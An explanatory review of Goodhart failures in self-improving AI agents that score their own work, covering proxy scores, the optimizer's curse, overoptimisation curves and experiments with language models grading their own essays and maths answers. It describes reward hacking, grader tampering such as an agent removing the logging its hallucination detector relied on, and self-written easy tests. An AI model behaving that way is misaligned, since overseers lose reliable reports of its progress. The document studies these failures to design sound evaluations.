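# Goodhart failure in agents that revise themselves against a score they compute

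## Agents that revise themselves and grade the result

A self-optimising agent is an AI system that proposes changes to its own instructions, code, stored notes or model weights and keeps those that score well. Most such agents today consist of a large language model and the software around it, but the idea is older. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, and the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who read the output and threw away the unproductive rules. Most present-day agents have neither a proof nor a user to filter their changes, and rely on a score instead.

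A problem arises when an agent also produces the score it is trying to improve. It may grade its own work, write the tests the work must pass, or have access to the files an evaluator reads. The score can then rise while the work stays the same or gets worse. This is a Goodhart failure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

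### The loop

One example is an agent that summarises commercial contracts for a firm's lawyers. It works from written instructions (its prompt), which it may rewrite, and it rates its own summaries. One round has five steps.

1. Propose a change. The agent reads its current instructions and drafts a new version, perhaps with an added line that tells it to open with the termination date. The new version is the candidate and the version now in use is the incumbent.
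2. Run it. The agent summarises a batch of contracts, say forty, under each version.
3. Score it. The agent reads every summary and gives it a mark from one to ten. Each version's score is its average mark.
4. Accept or reject. If the candidate has the higher average, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the agent discards it. The rule that settles this is the acceptance test.
5. Repeat, starting from whichever version survived.

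In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) compared ten acceptance tests that differ in strictness. Their "greedy" rule accepts any candidate that solves more of the batch than the incumbent, which is close to the rule in the contract example. A "paired" rule also requires the lead to be statistically significant, and a third kind adds a veto if the candidate does harm that the incumbent did not.

### What the agent can revise

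Ren and colleagues describe an agent as the underlying model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic that connects the model to the world. They define self-improvement as a lasting change to either part. For example, an agent that drafts contracts revises itself when it writes a correction into its standing instructions, which then apply to every later contract, but not when it corrects one draft and forgets the correction.

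Prompts are the easiest part to change. GEPA, a current optimiser, rewrites the prompts around a model whose weights stay fixed. Other agents rewrite code, which in the contract example could be the program that cuts a long document into passages. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that edits its own program while the program is running, including the code that decides what to rewrite. Its four basic actions are to read its present code, call a scoring function to see how that code performs, write new code, and start the cycle again.

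An agent can also revise its memory, for instance by adding a note that liability caps often sit in a schedule at the back. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a playbook of lessons. The agent wrote four new entries from the notes of its earlier runs, but an automatic gate compared the updated version with the current one and rejected the update. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) instead edits its own weights each night. It runs the edited copy and the previous night's version on the same tasks with the same random seeds, then looks at the difference in results along with its standard error.

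Many systems revise several of these at once. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), each candidate consists of a program, the runtime checks the agent wrote for it, and the agent's notes. The agent can therefore change part of what checks its program.

### Two scores

The proxy score is the number that the loop uses to choose between versions. The true score is performance on what the designers want. Write Ĵ for the proxy score and J for the true one. The contract agent accepts a candidate when

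Ĵ(candidate) > Ĵ(incumbent),

while the firm wants to know whether J(candidate) > J(incumbent). J appears nowhere in the loop. Whatever assigns Ĵ is the grader. It can be a formula, a test suite or a model, and a language model in this role goes by the name of LLM judge.

Nobody observes J directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls J an idealisation that researchers approximate with independently written tests, expert review or some other imperfect instrument. For the contract agent, they might have a senior lawyer check each summary against its contract. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, allow for a true score that no program can compute, whereas an acceptance test has to stop and give an answer.

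In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from what it stands for. It may leave out features that matter, as when a summary's rating doesn't depend on whether it mentions the liability cap. It may include the right features with the wrong weights, so that readability counts as much as accuracy. Or it may measure something else that usually accompanies quality, such as length.

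An imperfect proxy does not always do damage. Neth points out that the proxy and the true value sometimes reach their maximum together, and Wahi gives a simple case. Suppose the contract agent rates every summary exactly two points too high. Its ratings are all wrong, but the versions are still ranked correctly. The acceptance test therefore makes the same decisions as it would with true scores, because only errors that favour one version over another can change them.

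Graders make such errors because they reduce a rich objective to a narrow signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as compression, in which the evaluator maps many different behaviours to the same score. A summary that explains the liability cap correctly and one that confidently misstates it may both get an eight. If the second is easier to produce, optimisation drifts towards it, since the harder work doesn't raise the score.

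Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in a way that does not serve the intended objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned grader, fitting the visible test cases, manipulating the test environment, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality. The clearest sign is a proxy score that rises from one version to the next while an independent measure falls. Wahi warns against treating that pattern as the definition, because an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work.

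Tampering is reward hacking in which the agent raises its score by changing the grader, or the record the grader reads, rather than the work. A contract agent that learns to pad its summaries is reward hacking, and one that overwrites the file of ratings is also tampering. Wireheading is an older word for much the same thing, common in work on agents that learn from rewards.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

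Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording covers two outcomes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when optimising the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed, with harm more likely when the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large discrepancies are not too rare.

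In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures by mechanism into four variants, which the contract agent can illustrate. They call the party that optimises the measure the regulator.

- Regressional: when the agent keeps the instructions with the highest average rating, it selects partly for good summaries and partly for ratings that came out too high by luck or error, so the winner is usually worse than its rating.
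- Extremal: ratings tracked quality among ordinary one-page summaries, but many rounds of revision lead to instructions that produce twenty-page summaries, where the old relation between rating and quality no longer holds.
- Causal: thorough summaries tended to be long and to earn high ratings, so the agent tells itself to write at greater length, which raises the ratings and adds no information.
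- Adversarial: a summarising agent whose own goal is a high rating, where the firm's goal is accuracy, words each summary so as to mislead whatever grades it.

The causal case adapts an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a learned grader learns to treat answer length as a sign of quality because informative answers happen to be longer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, argues that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Fixing one therefore does not fix the others. The extremal variant is especially hard to foresee because it may not show under weak optimisation, so ten rounds of the contract loop without a visible problem are little evidence that the hundredth will go well.

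Tampering is hard to place among the four variants of Goodhart failure. Manheim and Garrabrant classify setting the measure directly as causal when the regulator does it, as in their example of a teacher who changes the grades, and as adversarial when another agent with different goals does it. An agent that grades itself regulates its own loop, while its designers regulate the agent. If it overwrites its ratings file, the failure is causal when the agent is treated as the regulator and adversarial when its designers are. *Embedded Agency* leaves open whether wireheading belongs to one of the four variants or is a fifth.

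### Three ways the score can belong to the agent

A self-computed score is a proxy that the agent produces, writes the test for, or can alter. The score fails for different reasons in each case.

In the contract agent described so far, the model that writes the summary also marks it. This risks shared error, where the writer and the grader make the same mistake. A model that misreads an indemnity clause while summarising is liable to misread it again while marking, and then give the wrong summary full credit. Using fresh contracts does not solve this problem. Wahi notes that new inputs can expose an agent that has memorised old cases, but if the same biased judge marks them, a shortcut that works on that judge stays hidden.

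Now suppose the firm distrusts opinions and asks for a test. The agent writes a checklist (names both parties, gives the termination date, states the governing law), and a small program counts the items each summary satisfies. The count is exact, but the agent chose the items, so it can raise its pass rate by choosing easy ones or leaving out the clause it keeps getting wrong. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies this arrangement in its pure form. In every round, the agent edits two files, one with the program that does the task and one with the tests that produce the score it sees. The researchers hide a separate evaluation from the agent and use it to estimate the true score. *Blind to What They Can Fix* studies a mixed design, in which agents write their own checks but also learn from task outcomes and execution errors.

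The agent's remaining power comes from what it can access. Even if the firm writes the test and runs it on its own machine, the test may read a log in which the agent records the clauses it consulted. An agent that can edit the log, or the code that writes it, can change the result without changing the test or the summaries. In a case cited by So and colleagues, a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. The fault lies in the agent's permissions, so a better rubric or a more accurate judge would not fix it.

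With a fixed outside grader, the agent has none of these three powers. For the contract agent, the grader could be a panel of lawyers who mark the summaries against a key that the agent neither sees nor writes, which makes the evaluation a held-out check. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an automated version, a gate that adopts a change only if it brings a verified improvement, not a tie. The agent that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria. Correctness is judged by external verification, not by the model's confidence. Passing an old test suite is not enough for a change to be adopted, since a loop can overfit to tests that never change.

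That last precaution is there because outside graders have blind spots too. An agent that repeatedly revises itself against an unchanged grader can find whatever the grader misvalues, even if it has no influence over the grader. Wahi calls this fixed-evaluator adaptation. Moser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent able to predict the decisions of any automatic gate can exploit the gate like any other feature of its environment. Moving the grader outside prevents the agent from altering the verdict, the test or the record, but the score is still a proxy for the true one.

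None of these failures requires an intention to cheat. The terms "hacking" and "tampering" describe how a score rose and imply nothing about the agent's motives. The contract agent could fail this way even if it drew its edits at random from a list of stock phrases, with no idea what any phrase did. If one phrase makes the summaries sound more certain and the grader rewards certainty, versions with that phrase win slightly more often, so the phrase survives and others join it. Wahi makes the general point that the optimiser need not represent the grader's weakness, because retaining high scorers is enough to concentrate the output on it. Even the adversarial variant can arise this way, since *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some options that implement adversarial strategies, whether or not anyone put them there.

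## Why choosing the best-scoring version favours the grader's mistakes

A grader can score every candidate correctly on average and still overrate the one that wins. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and the size of the error can be calculated. The simplest way to choose by score is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The contract agent does this if it drafts a hundred versions of its instructions and adopts the one with the highest average score.

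### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. They assumed unbiased estimates, meaning that the errors on any given option average out to zero. The winner's estimate is still too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

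Ĵ(w) − J(w) ≥ Ĵ(w) − J(b) ≥ Ĵ(b) − J(b).

The first inequality holds because no candidate is truly better than b, and the second because no candidate scores higher than w. The right-hand side is the error on b, which averages zero because the scores don't affect which candidate is b. The error on the winner must therefore average zero or more.

When candidates have equal true worth and normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three candidates and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints. Equal worth is the worst case. If the candidates differ more, the truly best one wins more often and the overestimate shrinks, but slowly. It is still 0.54 for three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised that last figure from 0.22 in a published correction,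 because their original simulation contained an error. An agent that tries small edits to one prompt is probably close to the worst case, since its candidates differ little in quality and grading errors largely determine which one wins.

Now let the candidates differ. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score equals quality plus an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.55. To find what the winner is truly worth, one needs the rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both averages at zero, it reads

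expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the fraction is one half, and the winner's true value is about 1.77. An agent that trusted its score would report twice the progress it had made. The winner is still about 1.77 better than the average candidate, and drawing more candidates would raise that figure further. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent noise of this kind were a grader's only fault, true quality could never fall as the score rose.

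Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate, in a fixed proportion, with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. In the example this means halving every score. Companies face the same problem when they test product changes on random groups of users and launch the winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with the same kind of adjustment. Ben-Haim notes a practical difficulty, which is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. Halving every score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent's expectations improve but it still chooses the same candidate.

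### How quality can fall

Quality falls only if the highest scores are mainly the grader's mistakes. Suppose 99% of candidates are honest, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader scores each at its true quality. The other 1% are exploits, which have a quality of 0 but score 2. For the contract agent, an exploit could be a line in its instructions telling it to claim that a full legal review supports every summary.

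Best-of-n returns an honest candidate only if all n draws are honest, which has probability 0.99^n. The best of n honest candidates averages n/(n+1). Therefore

expected true quality = 0.99^n × n/(n+1),

and the expected score is the same quantity plus 2 × (1 − 0.99^n).

| Candidates drawn | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
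| 10 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Quality is highest with nine or ten candidates, and is exactly the same for both. With 69 or more, the agent would do better to pick one at random. Its score keeps rising as candidates are added, so the average score alone doesn't show that quality has started to fall.

This grader is right about 99 candidates in 100. If the firm checked its marks on fifty random candidates, there would be about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. Wahi notes more generally that a judge can agree well with reference labels on ordinary examples and still make a small class of exploitable mistakes. These are too rare to affect the agreement figure but common enough to dominate what an optimiser selects.

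### Noise and shared error

A grader's error has a part that changes each time it marks the same candidate and a part that comes back every time:

score = quality + repeatable error + noise.

Marking each candidate k times and averaging the marks divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves the repeatable error unchanged. In the example with normal errors, if the error is all noise, four marks per candidate raise the winner's true worth from 1.77 to 2.24 and lower its score from 3.55 to 2.80. Both figures approach 2.51 as the number of marks grows. If half of the error variance is repeatable, re-marking cannot raise the winner's true worth above 2.05 or lower its score below 3.07. In the example with exploits, re-marking does not help, because an exploit scores 2 every time.

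An error the model makes both when writing and when grading is part of the grader's repeatable error. It is worse than an unrelated blind spot in the grader because it also makes bad candidates more common. A model that misreads indemnity clauses will write the misreading into many of its summaries, which a grader with a different blind spot would mark down. With a shared error like this, exploits in the example might make up 10% of the candidates instead of 1%. Expected quality would then peak at 0.55 with only three candidates and fall to 0.32 by ten.

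Asking the model for a second opinion reduces only the noise, because that opinion rests on the same misreading. Researchers have measured how often the same model's outputs share errors on essays and maths answers. Using several different models is a better remedy but an uncertain one. Wahi warns that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing, in which case adding judges does not make their errors independent.

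### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true quality in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns reward), and tracked the gold score.

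They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which expresses how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance is back where it began. For reinforcement learning the formula that fitted was d(α − β log d). They settled on the best-of-n formula from runs of up to 1,000 candidates and then checked it at 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

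Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to the regressional effect, which slows the gains, and β mostly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation moves the model towards answers unlike any the proxy learned from. They also caution that their GPT-3 series models were too weak to manipulate a grader, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

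Methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, showed the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

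Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain the failure geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and policies further in that direction earn more. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, but this can lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, and the risk of the true reward falling grows with the angle between the two rewards.

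Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true reward rose and then fell. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The rate depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it can't be applied to language models. But the result does show that an imperfect proxy often does no damage, even under heavy optimisation.

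*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes that the true-quality curve can take as n grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The last is the least intuitive. Suppose the 90% of candidates that the grader ranks lowest are worth 0.5 each, the next 9% are plausible failures worth 0, and the top 1% are excellent and worth 1. The expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is then 0.46 with one draw, 0.27 with ten, and 0.63 with a hundred. The early direction of the curve therefore doesn't prove that a grader is useless or that it is sound.

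Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for best-of-n and any bounded true reward. This claim is too broad. If the top hundredth of those excellent candidates are really worthless exploits, quality still falls and then rises to 0.62 at a hundred draws, but it drops again to 0.37 by ten thousand. The result does hold for best-of-n when true quality changes direction at most once along the grader's ranking.

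In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and built a proxy that equalled the true reward except among its highest scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They compared best-of-n, which always picks the top-scoring answer, with a softened rule that usually picks it. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the softened rule produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were about fifty or more candidates. They needed true scores for a sample of answers to decide how much to soften the rule, and an agent that has only its own scores can't make that comparison.

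### Distance from the starting policy

A common precaution is to limit how far a system may move from where it started. For best-of-n one can calculate the distance. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the winner's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw lands anywhere with equal probability, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one. If there are no ties, this comes to

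KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

with natural logarithms. Ties can only reduce it, and Wahi credits Beirami and colleagues with showing that the formula is an upper bound in general. It gives 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and about 10 for 60,000, so best-of-n moves slowly by this measure even when it searches hard.

The KL divergence between the outputs before and after selection limits the damage the grader's errors can do, but only loosely. Wahi shows that if those errors all lie within a range of width w, the gap between score and true quality can grow by at most w × √(KL/2). With best-of-n, this limit exceeds w once there are twenty or more candidates, so it no longer helps, because the gap can never grow by more than w.

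A designer also can't use distance to judge which of two methods is riskier, because the risk depends on whether the movement is towards the grader's mistakes. If the exploits in the earlier example scored −1 instead of 2, the best of a hundred candidates would be worth about 0.99 instead of 0.36, but the bound on its distance would still be 3.6. Wahi gives a cleaner case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the grader wrongly gives the second a point. One policy puts most of its probability on the first output, which moves it to a KL of 0.280, and the grader's overestimate shrinks. Another moves only to 0.013 but shifts some probability onto the second output, and the overestimate grows from 0.33 to 0.40.

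Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike.

The safe distance also depends on how much the grader knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a grader that has learned from M comparisons between answers. In their model the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

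√min(log M, KL).

Once KL passes about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks harm. They tested the effect of more data by raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. If the result carries over to agents that grade themselves, it is discouraging, because such an agent can keep optimising without adding any outside comparisons.

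### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of optimising against a score: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt or other stored text. A grader that favours length can mislead all three. Training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest answers, and a prompt optimiser adds an instruction to elaborate. The methods differ in which outputs they can reach and in what a person can check afterwards.

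| | Weights | Selection | Prompts and stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lasts | A changed model | The scorer and the selection rule | A piece of text |
| Usual limit | Computing power, data, KL | Number of candidates | Number and length of edits |
| What people can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choices among them | Every added or deleted line |
| Main caution | Exploits can persist and are hard to trace | More candidates expose rarer grader errors | A small edit can change behaviour greatly |

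Wahi argues against ranking prompts as the safest thing to revise, even though they are readable and editing them leaves the model unchanged. A limit on edits restricts the text but not the behaviour, because one line can change every answer the system gives and many small edits can add up to a large change. He also proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. That condition would have to be proved separately for real systems, and a search through more policies may still fail to find the worst one.

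He illustrates this with a calculation on five outputs, without a language model, in which the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. A freely adjustable set of probabilities represents weight training, and a narrow family of adjustments represents prompt edits. In one version, the grader overrates two rare, poor outputs. With the freely adjustable probabilities, selection raises true reward to 0.68 and then drives it towards 0.10. The narrow family cannot concentrate on the rare outputs and finishes at 0.60. In the other version, the grader overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and the narrow family does very badly too, with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

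The narrow family therefore protected only against rare mistakes. Errors that the author and the grader share tend to be common, because the author makes them in its ordinary work, and an agent that revises only its prompt can easily reach them.

### When an imperfect score does no harm

A constant error, like the two extra points in the contract agent's marks, doesn't change any choice. A variable error is also harmless if it moves all candidates together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal worth, in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the bias disappears.

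A grader that ranks outputs correctly can pick the best single output, but it may not pick the version with the best average. Suppose one version writes two summaries worth 0.5 each, and another writes one worth 0 and one worth 0.9. The first has the higher average quality, 0.50 against 0.45. A grader that reports the square of the quality ranks any two summaries correctly, but it gives the versions averages of 0.25 and 0.41, so the worse version is chosen. In the setting of Karwowski and colleagues, the exact condition is that the proxy and the true reward rank all policies the same way, which happens only when the angle between them is zero.

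A grader's mistakes may be too rare for the search to find. An exploit that appears once in a million drafts has about one chance in ten thousand of appearing among a hundred candidates. But an agent that drew a hundred new candidates every hour would have a better than even chance of finding it within ten months.

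## Essays and maths answers graded by the model that wrote them

The simplest way for an agent to compute its own score is to use the same language model both to write and to grade. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this with college application essays and hired people to grade the same texts. The model only rewrote each essay in response to its own comments, with no change to its weights. Even so, with the weaker of the two models they tried, the model's grades and the human grades diverged within five rounds.

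### An author and a judge in one conversation

Pan and colleagues started from 23 essays by real applicants. In each round, a judge marked the current essay from one to ten against a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. An author then rewrote the essay. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

The online judge, which is the judge inside this loop, received earlier versions of the essay and the comments on them, and its advice shaped the next version. The researchers also ran an offline judge with the same model and rubric, but it received one essay at a time and had no influence on the rewriting. The 23 human raters worked like the offline judge. Three marked each essay, and none saw two from the same run.

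With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The online judge's marks then rose and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks throughout, so GPT-3.5 inflated its marks only when it was a participant in the conversation. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which the human marks also improved to the end. On the other parts, the gains in human marks stopped after one round or reversed.

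Pan and colleagues print one GPT-3.5 run in full, on an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The online judge gave the first four versions these marks:

| | Original | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The judge asked for deeper reflection before version 3. The author changed some words in the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. Version 4 repeats version 3 word for word, but the judge took off two points for detail and one for depth, so the marks contain noise as well as drift.

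To find out what caused the drift, the researchers independently varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three earlier rounds. The online judge's marks diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because the unequal combinations contain more context than the one-and-one combination, which did show a gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

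That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that no gap existed. The same model was also both writer and judge in every run, so the results don't show whether a different judge with the same history would have drifted too.

Any shared history includes the judge's own earlier marks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) isolates the effect of these marks by showing judges the same answer with or without an invented earlier score, which the prompt presents as genuine. It concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. The invented scores were all below the pass mark, so the test doesn't cover a run of rising marks like the one above.

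GPT-4 inflated its marks less. Its marks rose above the human marks in the middle rounds, but the human marks also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues take this as a hint that stronger models are less prone to inflating their marks, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, went further and trained models on their own verdicts. This July 2026 preprint uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with definite answers, so a program can measure true accuracy. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One round of training has four steps.

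1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, now with instructions to act as a strict grader, scores each answer between 0 and 1 without an answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. The program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

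The held-out check compares the final number in each answer with the number in the dataset. Neither the writer nor the judge receives the result, and the test questions are separate from the training questions. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. True accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. When allowed to reason, the same model got 84% on a related set of problems. The restriction produces many errors on questions with known answers, as a substitute for problems that are too hard for the model. A model kept from reasoning may make different errors from one at the limit of its ability, but there is some evidence that models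 overrate their own work without the restriction too. Before any training, the smallest Qwen3 model, with reasoning allowed, was right on 30% of programming problems but passed its own work at a rate 27.5 points higher.

Training changes the model that both writes and grades the answers, so the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by giving the new answers to a saved copy of the original judge. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Zhou also tested whether this kind of training inflates the pass rate whatever it rewards. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

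The failure doesn't always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise.

The failure can also occur without training. Zhou had the smallest Qwen3 model write sixteen programs for each of 120 problems and choose among them by its own verdicts. The gap between the pass rate according to the model and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of sixteen, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests went from 27% to 29%.

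### How large the gap can get

Let a be the writer's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate p is then

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

The first term counts wrong answers that pass and the second counts correct answers that fail. Since f can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had a = 0.209, t = 0.964 and f = 0.651, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training left t almost unchanged and raised f to about 0.91.

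This bound holds automatically if the pass rate and the accuracy describe the same answers, because no pass rate can exceed 1. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but that is true only if a is the accuracy before training, as in Zhou's tests. The bound then relies on training not making the model less accurate. How close the gap comes to the limit is more informative than whether it stays within it.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
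|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, related maths problems, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the gap is negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. An agent that is usually right can't overrate itself by much. But designers tend to want self-improvement on tasks where the agent mostly fails and can therefore overrate itself far more.

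### A panel of three judges

A natural defence is to use judges that took no part in the training. Zhou gave several such judges the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
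| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three required | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from the first and mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

The strict panel did so badly mainly because each member accepted most wrong answers on its own. Even if their errors had been unrelated, all three would have accepted 47% of wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The panel accepted about 55%, and the extra eight points come from shared errors. A panel that requires unanimity can't accept more than its strictest member, which here was Llama at 57%. About 97% of the wrong answers that Llama accepted also got past both other members, so adding them to the panel achieved very little.

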